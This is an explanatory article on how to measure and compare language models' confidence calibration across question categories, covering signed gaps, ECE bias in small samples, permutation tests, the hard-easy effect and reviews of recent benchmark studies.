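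Dilution explains most of the result in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026). The paper audits a separate program that monitors a coding agent and stops the run once the program is at least 95% sure of the outcome. Cao tested the program on ten agents, each time training it on the other nine. When it predicted success, its average confidence was 96.6% and the pooled gap was only +0.019, but the gap for GPT-5 mini was +0.186.

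GPT-5 mini accounted for 235 of the 2,465 predictions of success. Multiplying its gap by its share of the predictions gives 0.018, nearly the whole pooled gap, so the predictions for the other nine agents together were almost exactly calibrated. Cao also tested whether the program's errors differed widely between agents, and the results didn't meet the criterion set in advance. The pooled figure therefore described most agents fairly well but GPT-5 mini very poorly.

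Categories should not depend on the correct answer, because even a perfectly calibrated model would look miscalibrated when split that way. Suppose a model calls every item in a set harmful with 70% confidence, and 70% of the items are harmful. It is always right on the harmful items and always wrong on the benign ones, so its confidence minus its accuracy is −0.30 for the harmful items and +0.70 for the benign ones. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for models that flag harmful content, reports results split this way. Llama 3.1 8B has a pooled ECE of 0.368, but 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. These figures show that Llama flags too much, but not how well its confidence is calibrated for either kind of item. Splitting questions by subject avoids this problem, because the subject is known without the answer key.

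### Summaries that keep the categories visible

The simplest remedy is a table with the signed gap, accuracy and number of questions for each category. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, built one for Laya, a small model that reads a text and assigns probabilities to a list of options, such as the departments that could handle a customer's message. They grouped 1,065 synthetic questions by form instead of subject, but the arithmetic is the same:

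| Question form | Questions | Signed gap | ECE | Contribution to pooled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of 3 to 5 options | 681 | −0.054 | 0.054 | −0.035 |
| Choice of 11 or more options | 270 | +0.225 | 0.225 | +0.057 |
| Rating on 3 to 5 levels | 89 | +0.083 | 0.137 | +0.007 |
| True or false | 25 | −0.117 | 0.154 | −0.003 |
| All | 1,065 | +0.027 | 0.073 | +0.027 |

The last column multiplies each gap by the group's share of the questions:

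contribution of category k = (nₖ / N) × gapₖ

Before rounding, the contributions add up to the pooled gap. Khan and Misri plot them as a waterfall chart, in which each bar starts where the previous one ended and the last bar shows the pooled gap. The long bar for questions with many options rises, and the bar for questions with few options falls back more than half as far, so readers can see the cancellation at once. The chart is less useful for small categories. The true-or-false questions have the second-largest gap in the table, but their bar is almost invisible, so the chart works best next to the table of gaps.

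When there are too many categories for a table, a single number has to do. The mean absolute category gap is the closest to the signed gaps:

mean absolute category gap = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |gapₖ|

For Laya the score is 0.101, almost four times the pooled gap. Shaham, Ghinita and Shahabi (2023), in *Fair Spatial Indexing*, used the same score to check whether predictions about people were equally well calibrated in different neighbourhoods. They proved that the score is never smaller than the absolute pooled gap, and that dividing the groups further can never lower it. A benchmark divided into 57 subjects will therefore usually produce a higher score than the same benchmark divided into four broad fields, even for the same model. Comparing two models by this score makes sense only if the categories are the same.

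The mean absolute gap also leaves out errors that cancel within a category, as quiz respondent Baruch's did. The weighted average of the category ECEs includes them. For Laya, this average is 0.107, only slightly higher than the mean absolute gap, because within each of the two large groups the errors are in the same direction in every bin.

Khan and Misri emphasise the plain average of the four ECEs, 0.143, which is about twice the pooled ECE of 0.073. They attribute the difference to cancellation, but cancellation explains only about half of it, the rise from 0.073 to 0.107. The rest comes from giving the 25 true-or-false questions as much weight as the 681 questions with few options. This part may be mostly noise, because a perfectly calibrated model could by chance have ECEs as high as those of the two smallest groups.

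Equal weights can still be justified. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses them for its six domains, because pooling would let the easy domains dominate and mask poor calibration in the hard ones. This happens when the easy domains have more questions, since a pooled score weights each domain by its number of questions. That number often depends on how a benchmark's makers happened to collect the questions. When it does, equal weights are a reasonable choice, provided every category has enough questions to measure calibration.

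Reporting the worst category suits applications where poor calibration in one subject would rule out the model. But when there are many small categories, the worst one often ranks last just by chance. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, measured this effect with a different kind of prediction, a set of possible survey answers that should contain the true one 90% of the time. They checked how often it did in 12 groups of respondents, using 100 random splits of the data. Within a single split, the best and worst groups differed by 13.5 percentage points on average. When they first averaged each group over all the splits, the difference was only 5.6 points. A report on the worst category should therefore include the number of questions in it and whether the model was over- or underconfident.

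None of these summaries can show errors that cancel out within a category. Laya's gap on questions with few options was −0.054, but for individual kinds of material it ranged from −0.22 on Japanese texts to +0.15 on Arabic ones. With only about 27 questions per language, chance could explain much of that range. Still, any category may combine parts with opposite errors, and a table can show them only if it lists those parts separately.

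### Finding opposite errors without given categories

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, search for such parts automatically. Even multicalibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy in many groups at once, usually depends on someone specifying the groups. Their method works from the questions, the model's confidence and the grades:

1. Record the model's internal representation of each question, a long list of numbers, and the difference between the outcome and the confidence.
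2. Train a small network to rearrange the questions so that those with similar calibration errors lie close together.
3. Estimate the error for a new question by averaging the differences of nearby training questions, with the nearest counting most.
4. Mark the question as overconfident or underconfident if the estimate is more than 5 points from zero.
5. Measure calibration in both regions on test questions that played no part in the training.

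The training in step 2 rewards large local averages, whether positive or negative. A neighbourhood that mixes over- and underconfident answers has an average close to zero, so training pushes the network to separate them. Isolating every question would also earn a high reward, since a single answer always has a large difference, so a penalty for neighbourhoods with too few questions prevents this. In a simulation with one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated cluster of questions, the overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, but the method's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

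Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then tested 12 models from the Qwen3, Ministral 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All were base models, without assistant training, because their confidence covers a wider range. Three of the benchmarks were multiple-choice: MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. On the fourth, HH-RLHF, the models had to predict which of two chatbot responses a person had preferred. The table shows how far the calibration error of the worse region exceeded that of the whole test set, using a smoothed version of ECE without bins:

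| Benchmark | Models with an excess of at least 0.06 | Models with an excess of 0.005 or less | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0.132 (Qwen3 8B) |
| MMLU | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0.124 (Llama 3.2 3B) |
| MedMCQA | 3 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 0.084 (Llama 3.2 1B) |
| MMLU-Pro | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0.110 (Gemma 3 1B) |

In 18 of the 48 combinations, the overall score understated the error in some region by at least 0.06. The count is 11 of 36 on the multiple-choice benchmarks, which are a better guide to over- and underconfidence than HH-RLHF. On HH-RLHF, confidence meant the model's probability that people preferred the first response, even when the model favoured the second. "Overconfident" there means that the model overestimated how often people preferred the first response, which is not the same as being too sure of its own choice.

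These counts also include dilution, because the excess is large whenever one region is much worse than the whole, whether or not another region errs in the opposite direction. So strong cancellation occurred in at most 18 of 48 at that threshold, as far as this method could detect.

The worse regions were often large, but some were tiny. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report that the worse region held 41% of the test questions on average in those 18 combinations, although the sizes they list for the individual combinations average only about 26%. The largest excess on MMLU-Pro comes from a region with 0.7% of the test set, or about eight questions.

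A method that searches for bad regions will find some by chance. To measure this effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the training labels in six of the combinations, which left no real pattern to learn, and repeated the search 20 times for each. The average excess fell from 0.124 to 0.025 for Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, and from 0.135 to 0.063 for Qwen3 8B on HH-RLHF, so in the second case nearly half of the original excess could come from the search itself. The real excess was larger than the shuffled one in all six combinations, which is good evidence that the regions exist but weaker evidence for the size of the excess.

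On MedMCQA, all three Qwen3 models and all three Gemma 3 models had an excess of 0.004 or less. A small excess doesn't mean that a model is well calibrated. Some models were overconfident to a similar degree in nearly every category. Their overall score describes each category about as well as it describes the whole benchmark, so a table of categories would do little more than confirm that the error is uniform.

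Where hidden regions exist, they may not follow subject boundaries. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar examined Qwen3 8B on MMLU-Pro and found questions from different subjects mixed in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions, so a table by subject could miss part of this error. But the automatic search produces regions without names, and a user deciding whether to trust an answer about law still needs the gap between confidence and accuracy for law.

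## Choosing categories and separating them from noise and difficulty

To measure the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy in law, an experimenter first has to decide which questions count as law. If the gap is larger in law than in history, the model may really be less well calibrated in law. But chance or harder law questions can produce the same difference.

### Ways to divide the questions

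Researchers usually group questions by subject, because benchmarks such as MMLU come with subject labels and users can tell which subject their question belongs to. *I-CALM* (2026) compared GPT-4o mini's calibration across the subjects of MMLU-Pro, with 95% intervals and five rewordings of the prompt per subject. Most subjects had similar scores, but law and engineering had notably higher ECE and Brier scores. Both scores also rise when a confident model gets more questions wrong, so we can't tell from them whether the model assesses its answers differently in law.

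Subjects can differ in difficulty even when their questions share the same wording. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* uses the template "Name one X that satisfies Y" in all six of its domains. Llama 3.1 70B was nearly always right about languages and rivers, but much less often about regions and awards. Its confidence was also higher in the easier domains.

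Another option is to group questions by type of answer, such as dates, names, numbers or multiple-choice letters. This keeps grading uniform within a category, along with the chance of guessing correctly, which is one half for true-or-false questions and one quarter for questions with four options. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) instead divides its questions by task, into mathematics, spatial problems, word lookup and questions with unknowable answers. A human tester got 92% of the spatial questions right and 28% of the unknowable ones, so these categories also differ in difficulty.

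Researchers can also divide questions by how famous their subject is, measured by its Wikipedia page views or the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on it. Famous subjects appear more often in training data, so fame roughly measures how much a model could have learned about them.

Comparisons between languages work best with translated questions, which keep the facts constant. In Kale's Marathi experiment, calibration was much worse only on the newly written regional questions. Comparing only those questions with English trivia would have made the language seem responsible for a problem that came at least partly from a lack of local knowledge.

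An experimenter can combine these divisions, for example by splitting each subject into famous and obscure entities, but each combination then needs enough questions of its own.

### Fixing the categories before scoring

The categories have to be final before anyone sees which answers were right. Otherwise it's easy to find a pattern in noise. Suppose an experimenter tries 20 irrelevant ways of splitting the questions in two, such as long against short or odd-numbered against even-numbered. On average, one of the 20 will show a difference in the gap between confidence and accuracy that passes the usual 5% test. If the experimenter reports only that one, readers can't tell it from a real finding.

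A written plan should list the categories, give a rule for questions that fit two of them, and set a minimum size below which categories are merged or dropped. Whoever assigns questions to categories should see only the questions, not the model's answers or the grades. If two people independently assign the same sample, their rate of agreement shows how well defined the categories are.

Exploring the data afterwards is still worthwhile, as long as the experimenter tests any new category on new questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, for example, searched for hidden regions using one set of questions and measured those regions on another.

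### How many questions a category needs

The signed gap is an average, over the questions, of confidence minus outcome. Its uncertainty follows from the usual formula for an average:

95% interval = gap ± 1.96 × s / √n

Here n is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of confidence minus outcome. If the model's confidence never varies, s depends only on accuracy a, and equals √(a × (1 − a)). At 70% accuracy that is 0.46, which gives these intervals:

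| Questions per category | Interval on one gap | Interval on the difference between two categories |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.18 | ±0.25 |
| 100 | ±0.09 | ±0.13 |
| 250 | ±0.06 | ±0.08 |
| 900 | ±0.03 | ±0.04 |

Making an interval three times narrower takes nine times as many questions. A random sample of 1,500 MMLU questions has only about 26 per subject, so most differences between subjects would be too small to distinguish from noise.

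The interval is narrower when the model's confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. If a model gave 90% confidence to every right answer and 40% to every wrong one, the interval would be half as wide. Asking ten different questions narrows the interval much more than asking one question ten times, because repetition averages out the model's randomness but not the luck of which questions are in the set.

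The bootstrap gives an interval without a formula. The experimenter draws n questions from the category at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The experimenter then computes the gap for this set, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval.

If questions come in groups, such as several about the same passage, the bootstrap should resample whole groups. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* resamples users, each of whom received ten recommendations. On a catalogue of businesses from the review site Yelp, 38.7% of GPT-OSS 120B's recommendations didn't exist, with a 95% interval of 35.4% to 42.0%. Treating the roughly 2,950 recommendations as independent would have given an interval about half as wide.

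The bootstrap fails in very small categories. If a model gets three out of three questions right with the same confidence, every resample is identical and the bootstrap interval has no width, whereas an exact binomial interval for the accuracy runs from 29% to 100%.

### ECE makes small categories look worse

The upward bias of ECE described earlier is larger in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated model's answers are spread evenly over five bins, with average confidences ranging from 0.55 to 0.95, its expected ECE is about 0.07 with 100 questions and 0.02 with 1,000. Someone comparing a subject of 100 questions with one of 1,000 could wrongly conclude that the model was three times worse calibrated in the smaller one.

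*Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) shows that the expected ECE falls steadily as the sample grows, and that it overstates the true calibration error most for well-calibrated models. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated how large a sample must be to detect miscalibration, using a version of ECE that squares the errors. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%, and they needed more than 10,000 answers to detect an error of 2%.

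The signed gap takes fewer questions to measure than ECE, so a category often has enough questions to show whether the model is over- or underconfident on average, even when it has too few to measure ECE. With 500 questions at 70% accuracy and constant confidence, a test would detect a true gap of 0.06 about four times out of five.

If ECE is needed to compare categories, the experimenter can draw the same number of questions from each. The experimenter can also simulate calibrated answers by keeping the model's confidence values, randomly marking each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence, and computing ECE. After many repetitions, a category's actual ECE is evidence of miscalibration only if it exceeds nearly all the simulated values. Roelofs and colleagues also found less bias when each bin held the same number of answers than when the bins had equal widths.

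### False alarms among 57 subjects

Checking many categories produces false alarms, even with a good interval for each one. If a model is perfectly calibrated in all 57 MMLU subjects, 95% intervals will exclude zero in about three of them on average, and the probability of at least one false alarm is about 95%.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. With 57 subjects, this makes each interval 1.7 times as wide. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, or 246 per subject on average, so for a subject of that size with 70% accuracy, the interval grows from ±0.06 to ±0.10. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged subjects, which suits a first screening.

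A test for category effects also has to compare each subject's gap with the gap in the other subjects, rather than with zero. A model that is overconfident by 10 points everywhere has no category effect, but its gap will be above zero in nearly all 57 subjects.

A permutation test does this for all categories at once:

1. Compute the gap in each category and a measure of how much the gaps differ, such as their weighted average distance from the pooled gap.
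2. Shuffle the category labels among the questions, leaving each question's confidence and grade together. Every category keeps its size but now holds random questions.
3. Compute the same measure again, and repeat the shuffle 10,000 times.
4. Count how often the shuffled categories differ at least as much as the real ones. If this happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, chance is an unlikely explanation.

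The history and chemistry example from the previous section had gaps of −0.10 and +0.10 on 100 questions each. Of the 200 yes-or-no judgements, 25 were confident but wrong and 25 were unsure but right. Fewer than 1% of shuffles would put the two gaps 0.20 or more apart, so the difference between the subjects is probably real, though the test can't show what causes it.

### A category with one question

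*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) shows what can happen without such checks. Its benchmark, KalshiBench, has 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi about events after the tested models' training. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best results, with 69% accuracy, and Nel breaks down its results by category. He names two weak areas, cryptocurrency and "science and technology", and suggests that calibration gets worse in such domains.

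The science and technology category contains one question, which Claude got wrong, so its accuracy there is 0%, with an exact 95% interval from 0% to 97.5%. In cryptocurrency, Claude got 4 out of 11 right, and the interval runs from 11% to 69%, which is almost as high as Claude's overall accuracy. Nel acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that results for small categories are unreliable, but still uses them to support one of its conclusions. The table of categories also leaves out politics and companies, which have 85 questions between them.

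Low accuracy isn't evidence of poor calibration. Claude's Brier score on cryptocurrency questions was 0.240, only slightly worse than its overall score of 0.227. Its probabilities there must mostly have been close to 50%, which is reasonable for questions it couldn't answer.

The benchmark's comparison between models also needs correcting. The prompt asked for the probability that the outcome would be "yes", even if the model predicted "no". GPT-5.2 predicted "no" for 231 of the 300 questions but gave only one probability below 50%, so it was almost certainly giving the probability that its own prediction was correct. Nel scored these numbers as probabilities of "yes" and got an ECE of 0.395, against 0.120 for Claude. Measured against the models' own predictions, the signed gaps are about +0.15 for GPT-5.2 and +0.04 for Claude. GPT-5.2 is still more overconfident than Claude, but the published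 ECE greatly exaggerates its overconfidence.

### The hard-easy effect

Even a large, well-chosen category can have a gap that comes only from its difficulty. Suppose a model gives 85% confidence to every answer, whatever the subject:

| Accuracy in the category | Confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| 85% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.85 | +0.25 |

The model looks underconfident in the first category and overconfident in the last, but it has no category-specific information about its own accuracy. It would easily pass the permutation test given enough questions.

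Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. People tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation, regression to the mean. Difficulty acts directly on accuracy, while confidence is only a noisy signal of it, so confidence changes less than accuracy does. A simple formula describes this:

gap in a category = overall gap − (1 − b) × (accuracy in the category − overall accuracy)

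The number b is how many points confidence rises when accuracy rises by one point. If b is 1, every category has the same gap. If b is 0, as for the model whose confidence is always 85%, the gap changes by one point for every point of accuracy. If b is between 0 and 1, hard categories look more overconfident than easy ones.

Chance adds to the effect, because the gap is computed from the accuracy. If the model was unlucky in a category, its accuracy there is lower and the gap is therefore higher. To avoid this, the experimenter can measure each category's accuracy on half of its questions and the gap on the other half.

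Michael and colleagues report the averages given earlier, 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. (Weighting their results for the six question sets by number of questions gives about 81% and 72%, but the gap is still +9 points.) They preregistered their study, publishing their analysis plan in advance, but their comparison of hard and easy question sets was post hoc, and those sets differ in much more than difficulty. So they built LifeEval, which varies the difficulty and keeps everything else the same.

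Each LifeEval question gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the true probability, so there is no luck in the grading. Averaged over the 11 models, the results for the narrowest and widest ranges were:

| Range | Mean confidence | True probability | Signed gap |
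|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

Confidence rose by 46 points and the true probability by 82, so b was about 0.56. The same models went from strong overconfidence to underconfidence on the same kind of question because the range got wider.

The strength of the effect varied greatly between models. Michael and colleagues regressed each model's overconfidence on question difficulty, which gives a slope of about 1 if the model's confidence does not change with difficulty and 0 if it adjusts fully. The slope averaged 0.73 for the ordinary chat models and 0.17 for the reasoning models, and ranged from 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 to 1.00 for Claude Haiku 3. Some reasoning models may have low slopes because they memorised the life tables. A model acting as judge found strong signs of memorisation in 71% of DeepSeek-R1's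 replies. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also had a low slope, 0.18, but the judge found strong signs of memorisation in only one of its replies.

The hard-easy effect also explains why lowering confidence in every category, as Answer-Free Confidence Estimation did, can reduce overconfidence in hard categories but cause underconfidence in easy ones.

### When the catalogue sets the sign

The recommender study mentioned above comes close to the extreme case of constant confidence. Across the 12 pairings of four models with three catalogues, average confidence ranged from 67% to 86%, while the share of recommended items that existed ranged from 39% to 99%.

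| Catalogue | Recommended items that exist | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Films (MovieLens) | 97% to 99% | All four models underconfident |
| Businesses (Yelp) | 61% to 88% | Three underconfident, one overconfident |
| Toys (Amazon) | 39% to 51% | All four overconfident |

The variance in average confidence was about three times as large between models (19.2) as between catalogues (6.0). Each model stayed close to its own usual level across catalogues, such as 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85% for Mistral Large. Whether that level was too high or too low depended on the catalogue's difficulty.

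One possible reason, according to *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, is that the prompt for confidence led the models to rate how good a recommendation was, when the researcher wanted the probability that the item existed. If so, the gaps fairly describe the numbers that users would see but are a poor test of the models' knowledge of the catalogues.

Whether a model looked over- or underconfident also depended on the grading. To decide whether an item existed, the study needed a rule for matching titles, since a film or toy can have several names. A person checked a sample of the Amazon titles and found 49% in the catalogue. A common fuzzy-matching rule, run over the whole catalogue, found 94%. With that rule, all four models would probably have looked underconfident about toys. The study used a more accurate matcher, but it still made mistakes on 22% of the Amazon items,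 compared with only 2% of the films. A permutation test put the probability of such differences between catalogues arising by chance at 0.0008. Experimenters should therefore check their grading separately in each category.

### Is it a Dunning-Kruger effect?

Some researchers give a psychological explanation for the same pattern. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the claim that people with little skill overestimate themselves because they also lack the skill to recognise their mistakes. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, tested four models on 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks and found that the weakest was by far the most overconfident:

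| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap | Correlation of confidence with being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | +72.4 points | 0.104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | +27.0 points | 0.175 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | +10.6 points | 0.140 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | +18.6 points | 0.011 |

The statistical explanation fits these figures better. Kimi K2 was less confident on average than either Gemini model. Its gap was 54 points larger than Gemini 2.5 Pro's only because its accuracy was 58 points lower. Any model that gave 96% confidence for every answer and got 23% right would have the same gap, whether or not it was poor at detecting its mistakes.

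Here the least accurate model's confidence separated right from wrong answers better than the most accurate model's did, although all four correlations are low. If weak models were worse at recognising their errors, the opposite should hold. Calibration also did not improve steadily with accuracy, contrary to what Ghosh and Panday suggest, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model but had a larger calibration gap than Claude.

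Some of the data also look faulty. Kimi K2 got 6.6% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage. Guessing at random among the four options would get about 25%, so many of the model's answers were probably cut off or misread. The paper also reports a standard deviation of 41 for Claude's confidence, but numbers between 0 and 100 with an average of 86 can have a standard deviation of at most about 35. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is also impossibly high. Until someone reanalyses the raw answers, the study is weak evidence for either explanation.

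### Comparing categories at the same accuracy

A difference in overconfidence between categories is real even when it comes from difficulty, and someone who relies on a model's legal answers needs to know if the model is overconfident in law. But to claim that the subject itself affects overconfidence, an experimenter has to compare, for example, legal and history questions of the same difficulty.

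The most direct way is to find categories in which the same model has about the same accuracy. The figures published by Michael and colleagues allow this for four models that solved nearly all the logic puzzles from the law school admission test. They were about as accurate on the reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test:

| Model | Logic: accuracy | Logic: gap | Reading: accuracy | Reading: gap |
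|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 96.5% | −15.0 points | 97.7% | −22.1 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.3% | +4.4 points | 94.2% | −7.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | +1.5 points | 98.8% | −6.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.5% | +1.0 points | 98.8% | −10.3 points |

The other seven models got 29% to 45% of the logic puzzles right and were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. Most of the overconfidence on logic puzzles therefore comes from models that couldn't solve most of them. But a smaller difference between the categories remains when accuracy is similar. All four models in the table had a gap 7 to 12 points higher in logic than in reading, and differences in accuracy explain at most about 2 of those points. This looks like a real category effect, perhaps because a logic puzzle has a provable answer, while the answer to a reading question often depends on interpretation. However, the comparison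 uses only 86 logic and 173 reading questions, and Michael and colleagues had dropped 144 logic puzzles that at least one model didn't answer in a usable form.

When no categories match, the experimenter can reweight the answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, developed this method for comparing models. They start from the same problem, that a model with constant confidence q and accuracy a has an ECE of |a − q|, so its calibration seems to change whenever its accuracy does. To bring a set of answers to a target accuracy t, they give each answer a weight:

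weight of a right answer = t / a

weight of a wrong answer = (1 − t) / (1 − a)

In 72% of 120 comparisons between models, at least one of their three ways of controlling for accuracy changed which model had the better ECE. The weights work equally well for two categories. The signed gap at the target accuracy is then:

t × (mean confidence in right answers) + (1 − t) × (mean confidence in wrong answers) − t

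In the history and chemistry example, the model was confident in 83% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones in both subjects. If its accuracy were 75% in both, both gaps would be zero. The difference that passed the permutation test came entirely from chemistry having more wrong answers.

But the reweighted gap no longer measures calibration. Take a perfectly calibrated model that gives 90% to every history answer and 60% to every law answer. If the answers in each category are reweighted to 75% accuracy, the model appears overconfident by 15 points in history and underconfident by 15 in law, although it adjusted correctly to the difficulty of each. The method can show whether a model assigns confidence to right and wrong answers the same way in two categories, but its result is unsuitable for correcting the model's confidence.

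### Modelling difficulty directly

A third approach gives every question a difficulty score, such as the share of other models that get it wrong. The experimenter then fits a regression that predicts confidence minus outcome from difficulty and category. The coefficient for law estimates how much higher this difference is in law than in history for equally hard questions. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses a similar method for image classifiers, removing the part of each calibration score that the model's error rate predicts. The permutation test can also account for difficulty if the experimenter shuffles labels only among questions of similar difficulty.

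The difficulty score can't be based on the tested model's own answers, or luck will again affect both sides of the comparison. Asking the model how hard a question is doesn't work well either. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that models taking a graduate economics exam could identify the very hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the rest hardly tracked their own success. Other models' results are a better guide, but still imperfect, because a question that is hard for most models may be easy for one that was trained on the answer.

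### Checking within levels of fame

Differences in how famous the entities are can look like differences between subjects in the same way. Suppose a model's gap is −0.05 on famous entities and +0.25 on obscure ones, in both history and sport. If 80% of the history questions and 20% of the sport questions are about famous entities, the overall gaps are +0.01 in history and +0.19 in sport. The difference disappears when the experimenter compares the two subjects separately for famous and obscure entities.

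The recommender study shows how much popularity can affect overconfidence within one category. Of Mistral Large's recommendations, 52% existed for users whose next purchase was a popular toy, compared with only 28% for users whose next purchase was an unpopular one. The model's confidence was practically the same for both groups, so its overconfidence was about 24 points higher for the second group.

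In other settings, confidence does vary with fame, but only coarsely. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) asked eight model variants 200 factual questions, half about very famous entities and half about very obscure ones. The models saw a document that contradicted the right answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Across all the questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.305 with fame, measured by Wikipedia page views. This correlation came entirely from the difference between the two groups, as the models tended to answer 5 for famous entities and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure entities, the correlation was −0.005.

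Within that obscure group, confidence correlated weakly (0.134) with whether the model had known the fact before seeing the document. So the models knew a little about what they knew, beyond a sense of how famous something was, which the pooled correlation couldn't have shown. The contradicting document may have changed the ratings, so the correlation may be stronger or weaker in ordinary question answering.

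The fame of the answer also matters. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six older models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. Three of the models were too inaccurate on basketball to include. They counted how many Wikipedia articles mention both the entity in the question and the model's answer. Among wrong answers about films and songs, confidence rose with this count, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.66 after controlling for the fame of each entity. A model may confidently name a film's producer as its director because the film and the producer are often mentioned together. On basketball the correlations were close to zero, since articles rarely mention a player together with a particular city.

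The title's claim that wrong answers are popular holds less consistently. The wrong birthplaces ChatGPT gave were typically much better known than the right ones (a median of 186 Wikipedia language editions against 75), but the wrong film directors it gave were typically more obscure (a median of 5 against 21).

Because the model chooses the answer, the answer's fame can't define a category in advance, but the analysis can still include it as a property of each answer. When Ni and colleagues trained a small network to predict correctness from confidence, adding the count of shared articles raised the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877 but barely changed the ECE, from 0.052 to 0.050. The count therefore helped tell right answers from wrong ones, while training on graded answers had already removed most of the overconfidence.

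## What category-level measurements of recent models show

The largest recent studies that compare models' confidence across categories rarely report signed gaps between confidence and accuracy. Some report discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which can be excellent in a subject where the model is badly overconfident. Others count how often a model declines to answer, which depends on its instructions as well as its confidence.

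### Discrimination by subject in 33 models

In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) tested 33 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 from each of six domains. Cacioli had assigned 56 of MMLU's 57 subjects to these domains in advance. Each model chose an answer and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply. Cacioli scored these confidence ratings with AUROC, which measures discrimination.

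| Domain | Mean AUROC | Models for which it ranked first | Models for which it ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

The applied domain, which includes law, medicine and accounting, ranked first in all 500 bootstrap resamples. Its lead over every domain except factual recall remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No other difference between two domains was significant, although natural science and formal reasoning each ranked in the bottom two in more than 90% of resamples.

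Cacioli suggests that professional questions depend on specific facts, so a model may have a clearer internal sign of whether it knows the answer, whereas on a formal problem it can follow plausible steps to a wrong result. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it would also predict a high score for factual recall, which came a distant second.

The ranking doesn't show where the models were most overconfident. On average they got 83% of the applied questions right, the lowest share of the six domains, and 92% of the humanities questions, the highest. A model with these average scores that stated 90% confidence on every question would be overconfident by 7 points in the applied domain, which had the best discrimination, and underconfident by 2 points in the humanities. Cacioli has published every answer with its confidence, so anyone can compute the actual gaps.

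The ranking also describes the models as a group and is a poor guide to any one of them. Cacioli randomly split the questions into halves and computed each model's six domain scores on both. The typical correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.16. Overall AUROC was far more stable, with a correlation of 0.87 across models. The domain scores are less stable because recent models make few mistakes on MMLU, which leaves few wrong answers to compare with the right ones. A typical model got 20 of a domain's questions wrong, and in 28 of the 198 combinations of model and domain, the model gave fewer than 10 wrong answers.

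Gemini 2.5 Pro had the widest spread in AUROC across categories, from 0.889 on applied questions to 0.485 on natural science, which is no better than chance. Cacioli rules out sampling noise because the two 95% intervals don't overlap. But the interval for science, 0.470 to 0.497, is suspiciously narrow. Nearly all the wrong science answers probably had the same top confidence, so every bootstrap resample gave almost the same result. Gemini was also the most extreme of 33 models, and its run stopped after 981 questions.

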